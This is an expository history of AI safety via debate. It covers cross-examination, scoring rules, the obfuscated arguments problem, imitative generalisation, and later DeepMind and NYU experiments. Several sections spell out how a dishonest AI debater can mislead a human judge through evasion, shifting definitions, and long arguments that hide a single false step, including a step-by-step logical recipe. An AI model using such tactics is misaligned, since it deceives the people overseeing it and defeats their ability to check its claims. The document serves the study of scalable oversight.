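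In what the team called cross-examination, the software saves a copy of an AI debater whenever the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters and show the judge the answer. The copy has no information about which part of its argument is now under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning of an ambiguous term. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice.

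| What the copy answers | What the honest debater does |
| --- | --- |
| Only the ice | Disputes the spill: more ice under water need not mean a larger total. |
| The ice and the air | Disputes the increase: the total is still 920 litres. |
| Sometimes one and sometimes the other | Asks several times and shows the judge two answers that conflict. |
| Neither, or no clear answer | Rephrases the question, then shows the judge that the opponent is being evasive. |

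The last row is the weakest. The team argued that a liar must eventually say something definite to win, and that the honest debater could then quote the liar's earlier refusal to commit to it. But they thought a clever mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still break the method. They wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but again they gave no figures.

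Barnes and colleagues also worried about using it in training. The two debaters are copies of the same model, so each can predict what the other will say. A dishonest debater does best if it is unpredictable to its opponent but perfectly predictable to its own earlier copies, so that their answers match. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose unless they choose the same move. All four players are identical and teammates have no secret way to coordinate, so their opponents can guess any plan they can share. The team thought this game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would be content to keep, and that training might be unstable as a result.

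### From PSPACE to NEXP

With ideal players, cross-examination also lets debate settle a wider range of questions. In the 2018 theorem, debate can settle questions in the class PSPACE. It cannot go beyond that, because a computer could work out who wins a perfectly played debate by searching the possible transcripts one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes. To go further, the judge has to be able to rely on something longer than the transcript, which copies of a debater can provide.

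Alice and Bob are debating a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries, and the judge can use a short rule to check whether any two are neighbours. Alice claims, wrongly, that three colours are enough to colour the map so that no neighbours match. In an ordinary debate, Bob can ask for the colours of countries 5 and 9, which are neighbours, and Alice can say red and blue. Her answers only have to be consistent with those already in the transcript, and on a hard map the transcript is too short for Bob to force a contradiction.

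Bob can now ask one copy of Alice about country 5 and another about country 9, and neither copy knows about the other question. If the copies make up colours on the spot, Bob can ask several of them about the same country and show that they disagree. Their only safe policy is to answer from one complete colouring fixed before the questions began. But every complete colouring of this map has two neighbouring countries with the same colour. Bob can find them because he has unlimited computing power in the theory, and the judge only has to look at two colours. If Alice had been right, her copies could have followed a correct colouring, and Bob would have found no such pair.

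The complete colouring is the kind of enormous proof that defines the class NEXP, and the judge checks only two entries in it. Barnes and colleagues made the same argument about a long computation. Debaters can find a false step by repeatedly halving a computation, as they did with the count of primes, if they can describe the computer's memory exactly at each point. If the memory holds more than fits in the transcript, a liar can describe the halfway state vaguely and then reinterpret that description to suit whichever half the opponent attacks. Asking copies for single bits of the state prevents this.

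Evan Hubinger, who had advised the team on its rules, ranked proposals for training safe AI by complexity class in two 2020 posts, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. He put debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP. Both results, like the 2018 theorem, assume perfect play. A reader of the first post pointed out that no real machine can play perfectly. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as people trust a learning method more if they can prove that it would work with unlimited data and computing power.

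(*Debate is efficient with your time* uses "cross-examination" for its own way of checking a written-out calculation, in which nobody questions a copy.)

### Loops, probabilities and linked claims

During 2020, the team changed the rules again. If a randomly chosen debater picked the claim for the next round, a liar could use every turn to return to the same question, and the debate might never reach a point the judge could decide. A liar who can always force a draw is about as much of a problem as one who wins, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

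The team deducted a small part of a debater's score for making the choice. If neither debater wants to give up the points, the debate ends. If both do, one of them is picked at random. Suppose a debater loses one point for each choice and earns ten for exposing a false claim. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach the flaw gains six points overall. A dishonest debater who keeps choosing where to attack a correct argument loses a point each time and never finds a flaw. As Barnes explained to Filan, this works because the debaters know where the mistake is, while the judge would only be guessing.

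Debates about uncertain claims needed a different scoring method. If a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, an honest debater will say so, but a dishonest one might say 99.99 per cent. If the judge awards the win to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater will win 98 times out of 100, and debaters trained this way will learn to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule prevents this by awarding points so that debaters do best, on average, when they state the probability they really believe. The team used a logarithmic rule, under which a debater who gave probability *p* to what turned out to be true scores log *p*. With natural logarithms, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater each time the claim is true, and about 5.3 points less each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator gains about 2 points and loses about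 10.6. The team also had the debaters aim for the highest average score instead of the most wins.

This leaves a problem with claims that depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater's argument rests on two claims, A and B, which cannot both be true if the honest answer is right. The honest debater is sure that one of them is false but does not know which. A debater who gives each claim a probability of 50 per cent seems to admit a 25 per cent chance that both are true. Under the team's rule, the honest debater answers each claim as if the dishonest debater's earlier claims were true. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true, which makes the chance of both zero.

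### Testing the rules on real people

Running these debates with people raised problems that an AI version would not have. When the team went back to using online workers as judges, many paid little attention or reasoned badly. The researchers therefore screened them, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. Any success would therefore have been with careful judges who knew little physics, rather than with the general public.

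Some debates turned into arguments about what the puzzle meant. To stop this, the team added a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge and answered the debaters' questions about the wording. This person could read other problems from the book to learn its usual assumptions, but did not see the debate or the answer.

The ability to copy a debater was the hardest thing to imitate. In one version, the two players told each other as much as possible about what they meant. If an answer under cross-examination was still a surprise, they went back to the original statement, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This had the same effect as committing in advance, but only if both players acted in good faith, since a losing player could keep sending the debate back.

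Another version used teams of two. One member of each team left the room while the others debated. If Alice suspected that Bob had changed his meaning, Bob's partner came in, read the debate only up to the original statement, and answered the same question as Bob. Alice's partner then saw both answers and tried to guess which had come from Bob's partner. If the guess was correct, Alice's team won the debate. The researchers had not tried this version when they published it, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a debater who thinks they are losing should challenge at once. The researchers later simplified the rule so that the absent partner just answers the questions.

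In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people to try to beat the debate rules. She wanted strong physicists who were "very good at argumentation and deception" and who expected a dishonest strategy to win. They would argue against trained honest debaters, and a judge would have five minutes to decide the final round. OpenAI offered the honest debaters $30 an hour. If the rules held up in a small pilot, the team planned to bring in more attackers or offer prizes for dishonest wins. In December, the team described a dishonest strategy that none of its rules could stop.

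## The obfuscated arguments problem, December 2020

The dishonest debater's strategy was to make a long argument containing an error that even they could not find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and wrote that they had no fix for it.

Both debaters know that the conclusion is false. The argument for it has many steps, nearly all of them correct, but one bad step is enough to make it invalid. Neither debater knows which step is bad. The honest debater can only say that the argument must contain an error and that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

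Obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate because honest arguments can look the same. A true conclusion may also need a long argument that a single error would ruin, and a dishonest opponent can claim that there must be an error in it somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. The judge needs a policy for when nobody finds an error, but always accepting the argument and always rejecting it both fail.

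| If nobody finds an error, the judge | Result for a long honest argument | Result for an obfuscated argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the argument | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Rejects the argument | Wrong answer | Right answer |

If each debater presents a long argument and neither can find a flaw in the other's, the judge has no reason to prefer either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

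The honest debater might still win by persuading the judge that the opponent would have found an error if there were one. The problem arises only when this fails. The claim may be untrue, the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it from long experience but be unable to explain it to the judge.

### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime without finding its factors. Finding them is far harder, and a widely used form of encryption depends on that difficulty.

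Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a primality test shows that it does, and offers a proof in two parts that the test is reliable. The first part is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma guarantees the test's result. The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies with two claims:

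1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that both claims seem equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but cannot tell which. Anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the honest proof's two parts must be wrong but that they don't know which.

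More rounds of debate do not help. The smaller factor of RSA-2048 is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so after about 1,024 halvings the debate reaches a single number, and the judge can check by division whether it is a factor. On almost every path it is not, so the dishonest debater's last claim is true. The honest debater is in the same position Bob was in during the prime-counting example when he could not count the primes himself.

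Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate. A reader asked why the judge could not check the whole honest proof, and in this case the judge probably could. Barnes told Filan that the proof would be fairly short, and that a mistake in it would obviously be easier to find than the factors. The honest debater could therefore argue that the opponent's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there isn't one. That reasoning is much less convincing when both arguments are long and concern the same subject, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

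### One false step among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe for these arguments. To defend an answer, the dishonest debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The dishonest debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each of those points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or can draw on so many false assumptions that the false answer is easy to support.

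Formal logic shows exactly how the error gets lost. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The dishonest debater defends F in two steps, where ⇒ means "implies":

- A
- A ⇒ F

Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is false. It is the first step if A is false and the second if A is true.

Next, the dishonest debater has to defend A, and does so by introducing a new statement B and offering B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. Offering B itself with B ⇒ A would add a false step if A were true and B false. With the two steps chosen, both are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. Which one is false depends on B. Using a third statement, C, to split A ⇒ F in the same way gives an argument with four steps and still only one error.

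| A | B | C | The only false step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | True | Either | B ⇒ A |
| False | False | Either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| True | Either | True | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | Either | False | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If nobody knows whether A, B and C are true, each step has a 25 per cent chance of being the false one. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of steps and halves that chance.

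| Rounds of splitting | Final steps | Chance that a given step is false | Chance that 20 random checks find the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

A single debate follows one path and ends at one step, so at depth 10 it has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the honest debater can do no better than guess at random. Even checking every step would require an extremely accurate judge. A judge who misjudged 1 per cent of steps would wrongly reject about ten good steps while looking for the bad one, and about as many in an honest argument of the same length.

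The rules that OpenAI's team developed do not solve this. Deducting points when debaters choose where to look works only if the honest debater knows where the error is. If each choice loses one point and exposing a false claim wins ten, the honest debater loses ten points reaching the bottom of this argument and has a one in 1,024 chance of winning them back. Cross-examination does not help either, because the dishonest debater can settle the whole argument in advance, and all its copies can then answer consistently.

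Irving and colleagues had also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater would learn that the opponent also thinks the conclusion is false, but not where the error is, because the opponent does not know either.

### What debaters with limited computing power can prove

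The theorems that debate could settle questions in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. OpenAI's team never expected to have such debaters, but hoped that a capable model could reason efficiently about a problem even if a full explanation in human terms might be exponentially long. The debaters would then explain only the part in dispute. But the knowledge that lets a model answer a question may not help it find the error in an argument that someone else has built differently.

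Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, where a single helper has to hand over a written proof. In debate, these are roughly the conclusions whose arguments the debaters could write out in full. An elaborate debate may then be unnecessary, because both debaters can write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through every step.

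A judge can trust some long arguments without reading every step, if a false conclusion would require many errors. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and could reach a false conclusion only if at least 100 of them were wrong. If the conclusion were false, checking 20 steps at random would find an error at least 87 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent if only one step were wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought that debate might still verify arguments too large for people to understand unaided. But they believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments this robust, or by ones small enough to search.

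Even an argument within MA may be too long to use. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a calculation can be short for an AI system but infeasibly long in a form people can judge. The length of the human-readable version can be any polynomial in the length of the AI system's own calculation. If it were the fourth power, for example, 1,000 steps would become a trillion.

Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of a claim even when they could not write out an equally convincing argument that a layperson could check step by step. A physicist, for example, may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, and trust them because they have worked before. Barnes described a similar case to Filan, in which an AI model learns a rule of thumb because it works throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well it had worked on each half of the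 training data and let its opponent challenge one of the figures. But an efficient model would not have kept a record of those results, so neither debater could say where a false figure came from.

This matters for safety because the team wanted models to reveal everything they knew. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also tell its supervisors about those consequences. Suppose the honest debater correctly expects a plan to do harm, but only because the plan resembles many harmful plans from training. The other debater offers a long argument that the plan is safe. The honest debater may not be able to find the error in that argument or prove that its own expectation is reliable.

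### The evidence from physics

The logical construction proves that obfuscated arguments exist, but a judge might well be suspicious of a debater who keeps making claims like (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To show that a judge could mistake such arguments for honest ones, the team needed examples on ordinary questions.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published three argument trees, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each tree has the wrong answer at the top, which rests on the answers to several subquestions, which in turn rest on others. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake. They saw no easy way to find it except by checking every part.

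They also published parts of two honest arguments for comparison. One had about 30 questions with less than half of it written out. The two debaters barely disagreed on its questions that were simple enough to judge. Their largest gap was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

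The other honest argument, about three icebergs, had more than 20 questions but had reached a final step on only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had looked at the ninth question, because they had not thought carefully enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. They would have had to restructure that part of the argument. Honest arguments written by people can therefore contain weak steps too, which makes them even harder for a judge to distinguish from obfuscated ones.

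The team found similar tactics in debates without structured rules, but could not tell how much they helped. Dishonest debaters in free-text debates could already evade questions or exploit ambiguity, so they had less need to hide an error carefully. Rules against those simpler tactics gave them more reason to use obfuscated arguments.

This was thin evidence for a general limit on debate. Besides Barnes and Christiano, the post names four people who took part in many of the debates and four of the contractors. It does not give the number of obfuscated arguments the team tried, how often they fooled a judge, or how long the honest debaters spent looking for the errors. One reader noticed that in the ball-on-a-string debate, the honest debater's probabilities were no better than those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether the team had shown the debates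 to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. One of the researchers replied, "Not systematically", and said they would be excited for someone to try.

Without that test, "neither debater can find the error" means only that these debaters did not find it in the time they had, and a more experienced physicist might have found it. The team also thought that AI models might be better than people at building such arguments. If so, a test with human debaters could understate the problem.

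In her interview with Filan the following spring, Barnes said the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy worked. They had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that someone could become good at making them with practice. She felt pessimistic herself, but did not think the evidence should necessarily convince other people. She said she might be suspicious of a mechanics argument that analysed forces where conservation of energy would usually be simpler, but she did not know quantum physics and would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like there.

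Later work has sometimes made the finding sound firmer than it was. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work" and suggest that debaters are likely to come to use it in some settings. They cite the December 2020 post, which reports no AI training. The post shows that people who had spent months on debate could write misleading arguments that they and their colleagues found hard to fault. This was a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it did not establish how often trained models would produce such arguments or how often a judge would accept them.

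### What was already known

Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with pointing out the underlying weakness years earlier, namely that the best play in a debate might require an impossible amount of computation.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* had described a related tactic a year before. In its mathematical model, debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge. A dishonest debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the solution. In a stronger version, the honest debater has to spend many turns explaining away one objection. The dishonest debater can keep this up until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. The honest debater in that model knows how to answer and needs only enough time, whereas extra time helps little against an obfuscated argument unless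 there is enough to check nearly every step.

According to the post, the new problem was that a dishonest debater could often create the difficulty on purpose, in ordinary language, and make it look like honest argument. Researchers had been able to hope that debate would fail only on special questions, such as how to factor a huge number. If the method works generally, a dishonest debater can make almost any question just as hard by choosing how to argue about it.

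### Suggestions from readers

One reader suggested that the honest debater should respond by debating whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step. It would work for RSA-2048, where the honest debater can explain that factoring is hard and checking a short proof is easy. But an expert who has worked through many physics problems may suspect an argument only because its approach feels messy and another feels cleaner. The judge lacks that experience and cannot check the feeling. A dishonest debater can also claim the same feeling about an honest argument.

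Barnes and Christiano had already looked for more objective signs of obfuscation. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but an honest one may too, because an expert has to replace intuitions and shortcuts with steps that a layperson can follow. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on every step being right, but the honest physics arguments were much the same.

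Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand, and read each other's. During the debate, the honest debater could quote a contradiction or an unsupported sentence, and the opponent would have to respond with a supporting passage. The researchers replied that this would work and was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But the method takes about as long as writing the whole argument, so it cannot extend debate beyond MA.

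Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an AI system that submits a large change to a program. Without recursion, the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. With recursion, it has to explain only the part that the other debater challenges. Their own protocol is one of several later attempts to keep that advantage. The debater who presents an argument loses if neither side can locate a flaw in it, so the protocol rejects some correct arguments.

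Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, gave his personal view in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, published in his newsletter in January 2021. He accepted that the problem looked challenging but was not sure it would matter in practice. He thought researchers should be able to handle it with whatever methods they used to make AI systems robust, meaning reliable on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. He did not name a method, said he felt very confused about how the problem interacted with robustness, and wanted to see more work.

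One such method might be to train the judge on obfuscated arguments in which researchers had planted the errors. This could help if the arguments shared a recognisable feature, even one nobody could put into words. If they shared none, the judge would learn either to distrust all long arguments or to trust them all. Nobody had enough examples in 2020 to know which case was more likely.

### The same problem in amplification

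In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions for an AI system to answer. This can go wrong even though there is no dishonest debater, because the person may choose subquestions that the system cannot answer.

Suppose the person wants to know whether RSA-2048 has any factors and divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,024 ranges, each equally likely to contain it. For each range, the system's best guess is that the factor is not there. That guess is right for 1,023 of the 1,024 ranges, but together the answers imply that RSA-2048 is prime. If the person had asked about a primality test instead, the system could have given the right answer. The researchers explained in reply to a reader that, in a less familiar subject, the person may not be able to tell a good set of subquestions from a bad one without working through all of them.

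A dishonest debater has a reason to look for a bad split, whereas a person using amplification might choose one by accident. But basic amplification has no honest debater to warn the person that the final answer is wrong.

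## The quiet period, 2021 to 2022

By April 2021, Barnes and Christiano had both stopped working on debate. Barnes was still at OpenAI, but she told Filan that she was doing miscellaneous safety strategy work and a few small machine-learning experiments. Christiano had left to start his own research organisation. Irving, who had come up with debate, moved to DeepMind and kept working towards it there.

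Public statements date these moves only roughly. Barnes and colleagues list all three among the main researchers on OpenAI's debates in the second half of 2019. The December 2020 post lists only Barnes and Christiano as researchers and thanks Irving for comments on drafts, so he had a smaller role by then. Irving's forum profile lists his past employers without dates. In July 2022 he was leading DeepMind's scalable alignment team and mentioned having used its Gopher language model for a year or two, so he had probably joined by mid-2021. In their interviews with Filan, neither Irving nor Barnes explained why Irving or Christiano had left OpenAI.

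### Imitative generalisation

Barnes and Christiano assumed that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step or by learning patterns from data. Debate is a way to check reasoning, and it works badly when a model relies on a pattern it cannot justify. The December 2020 post named two ways forward, which were to look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or to find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without defending it again in every debate. Barnes and Christiano were already thinking about an approach to the second problem, called "learning the prior" or imitative generalisation, and expected to learn more about it from machine-learning experiments or theory than from further trials with people.

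Barnes explained the approach to Filan with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A model trained in the usual way may learn that snow means husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. In imitative generalisation, a computer searches for a written guide to the breeds instead. People who know what dogs are, but know nothing about breeds, judge how plausible each guide is and then use it to label the photographs. The best guide *z* is the one with the highest value of

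log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is the probability people give to the guide being right before they see any photographs. The sum covers every photograph xᵢ with a known label yᵢ, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability people give to the correct label when they follow the guide.

Suppose people assign a prior probability of 1 in 10 to a guide that describes huskies as grey, fluffy and wolf-like, and 1 in 1,000 to the guide "look for snow". If both guides label the photographs equally well, the first remains 100 times more probable. Suppose also that people always put 95 per cent on the breed they choose and 5 per cent on the only alternative. If the snow guide gets one more photograph right than the first guide, its relative probability rises by a factor of 19, which is not enough to overtake the first. If it gets two more right, the factor is 361, which is enough. Human judgment can therefore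 rule out a silly pattern only if the data do not favour it too strongly.

People then use the winning guide to label new photographs, including the husky on grass, and a model trains on their labels. In a debate, a guide like this could provide evidence that the debaters can't. An expert debater may know from long practice that a physics problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy than by adding up forces. If the guide includes this rule, the debater can cite it instead of going back over every problem they learned it from.

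The researchers did not know how to build this for anything much harder than dog breeds. A guide to everything a large model knows would be too long to read and too slow to improve by trial and error. One guide that would score very well on the training data is "do whatever this neural network says", which brings back the original problem. Barnes suggested that the guide might be a neural network with notes on what each part does, and that people could check whether the notes were plausible. She told Filan that she had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, but that Christiano was vaguely optimistic.

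Imitative generalisation was meant to work alongside debate. Nobody could read the whole guide, so people would need debate or amplification to judge it. Later debates could then rely on it. But researchers would not learn how to write the guide from more debates between contractors about icebergs.

Barnes also mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems by debate, and she thought Christiano agreed. They expected to use something closer to amplification, and they studied debate because it was easier to think about and to test with people. To imitate amplification on a question with 30 parts, researchers need 30 people who each see only their own part, while a debate on it needs only two debaters and a judge. Barnes and Christiano assumed that a winning strategy for a dishonest debater would correspond to a flaw in amplification, so they cared little about the exact rules of debate. Once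 they had found a problem that no change of rules seemed to fix, the experiments had largely served their purpose. Barnes thought that Irving was more inclined to use debate itself for training.

She acknowledged that they had stopped early, once they felt "sufficiently convinced" that debate had a real limitation. She called the finding "really not very solid" and hoped someone would test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

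The theory was unfinished too. Barnes and Christiano had concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what a single helper could prove in writing. This is fairly easy to show when every step of an argument has to be true and neither debater knows where the error is. The opponent can then do no better than choose a step at random, so a random choice can replace the opponent. Many arguments also have points where any one of several reasons would be enough, and the researchers were less sure what could replace the debate for these. Barnes said the proofs had become a headache and that she had more or less given up on them.

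In 2026 Irving gave a similar account of how the experiments ended. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the team had quickly found and fixed one flaw after another until they reached obfuscated arguments and "stuck on that one". He said there was still no good solution.

### Irving's preparations at DeepMind

In July 2022, Filan asked Irving what had happened to debate, and Irving replied, "I'm still doing that stuff." The interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), covers three DeepMind projects. Irving described them as pieces of a larger system, not yet built, in which models would hold long debates over many rounds. His group had tried parts of that system but had not published the results, so more work on debate was going on in these years than the lack of papers suggests.

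In one project, a language model wrote questions meant to make another model misbehave. It could produce a million of them, so a classifier picked out the answers that looked like failures, leaving a manageable number for people to check. Irving called this a very primitive example of the self-play that debate requires, because only the attacking model could learn.

Another project, GopherCite, trained a model to support each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Human raters found the answers plausible and supported by the quotation 80 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 67 per cent on another. An answer can pass this test and still be false, and Irving had no figure for how often that happened. He wanted quotations because a debate has to end in something the judge can check, and few facts are known to everyone. He planned to let models use several quotations and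 answer an opponent's quotation with one of their own.

The third project, with Adam Gleave, was about how uncertain a reward model should be. A reward model predicts the ratings people would give. None of the three projects had two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge.

Irving had also changed his mind about the judge's role. In the 2018 design, the two systems debated and the judge decided at the end. He now thought it obvious that the judge should ask questions and say what they currently believed during the debate, so that a debater could correct misunderstandings before the decision. An honest debater who wanted to win would ask for this anyway. Filan worried that it would also help a dishonest debater learn to manipulate the judge. Irving answered that he would not feel safe with a method that worked only if malicious debaters understood people poorly.

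He was still confident that future models would critique themselves, but less sure of the details. The models he had were versatile but unreliable. Unreliability was acceptable in an attacker, which can fail most of the time and still find useful faults. But an honest debater that often makes mistakes will lose debates it should win.

### A critic without an opponent

Some of the people who had worked on debate at OpenAI went on to study a simpler method there, in which a model criticises an answer and nobody defends it. They included Long Ouyang, one of the four main debate researchers in 2019, and William Saunders, who had built the web interface for the debates. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., June 2022) presented this method as a basic form of the help that debate and amplification were meant to provide.

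Researchers trained models to imitate critiques written by people, mostly of short summaries. In one example, a summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. They were also 50 per cent more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that someone had written to mislead readers.

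The models learned by imitating critiques and got no reward for persuading a judge, so they had no incentive to mislead anyone. The result shows that models could already help people find errors, but it gives no evidence on whether an honest critic can beat a skilled liar.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could say what the flaw was. They found no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may know things they do not express as critiques. A debater with this limitation would struggle to rebut even an ordinary bad argument. To a judge, it would sound like an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, sure that there is an error but unable to point to it.

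### Reading questions at New York University

Outside the companies, a group at New York University tested whether people answer questions better after reading arguments for both sides. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published the results in April 2022 as *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Fourteen professional writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each in a single turn of up to 500 characters with one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers were harder to defend.

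The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some could look only at the story, some could also see both writers' quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments. From each question's three original wrong answers, the researchers used one that had fooled most earlier readers who were short of time, or that most readers of the whole story had picked as the best decoy, or both.

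| Why the researchers used this wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both reasons | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It fooled readers short of time | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the whole story picked it as the best decoy | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Judges who saw everything the two writers produced did 1 to 5 percentage points better than judges who had only the story. The quotations helped, but adding the written arguments did not. The quotations were themselves part of the debate, since writers on opposite sides had chosen them to persuade the judge. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters could only reveal evidence.

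Judges had little time to weigh the arguments. Two arguments and six quotations at their maximum length come to about 400 words, which take most people more than 90 seconds to read, but the typical judge answered in 57 seconds. More time might not have changed much, because accuracy in a pilot was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. In a survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

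Each writer had also argued without answering the other. Parrish and colleagues thought that debate might need replies, so they tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022). They hired new writers to attack the existing arguments, and chose the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes to answer after the original arguments and up to five more after the counter-arguments. They could also decline to answer, and the payments made this sensible when they were less than 60 per cent sure in one version and less than 75 per cent sure in the other.

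| Decline if less than | What the judge saw with the story | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

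These are the judges' final answers, after the second round. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a real effect of a few points in either direction, but it makes a large benefit from this format unlikely. Haste is also a weaker explanation here, because five minutes was plenty of time. In the pilot, good judges typically spent just over a minute on the first arguments and a little less on the replies.

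### What two turns can show

The experiment still left out most of what was supposed to make debate work. In one question, the judge has to decide what an alien ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them to bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the right answer is that the masters are probably bounty hunters, because they have set a trap. The debate ends there, so nobody can ask the dishonest side where the bounty hunters appear, and the dispute never narrows to a passage that would settle it.

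Even so, more turns may not have been enough. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later found judges equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models. Its judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, even when each debater spoke only once and could not reply to the other. Reviewers rated the New York University writers' arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, but the writers had little practice at debate. The null results could be due to the short format, the inexperienced debaters or both.

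The questions may also have been part of the problem. Parrish and colleagues noticed that some required interpretation, such as judging the mood of a story, and that a reasonable person could defend either answer. A better argument cannot reliably lead a judge to the official answer if the other one is nearly as good. The university's later debates had more rounds and kept the story hidden from the judge, and they did raise accuracy on similar questions.

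In April, Parrish and colleagues wrote that the results of their first study were not strong evidence against debate in general. After the second study, in October, they concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension questions, though it might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

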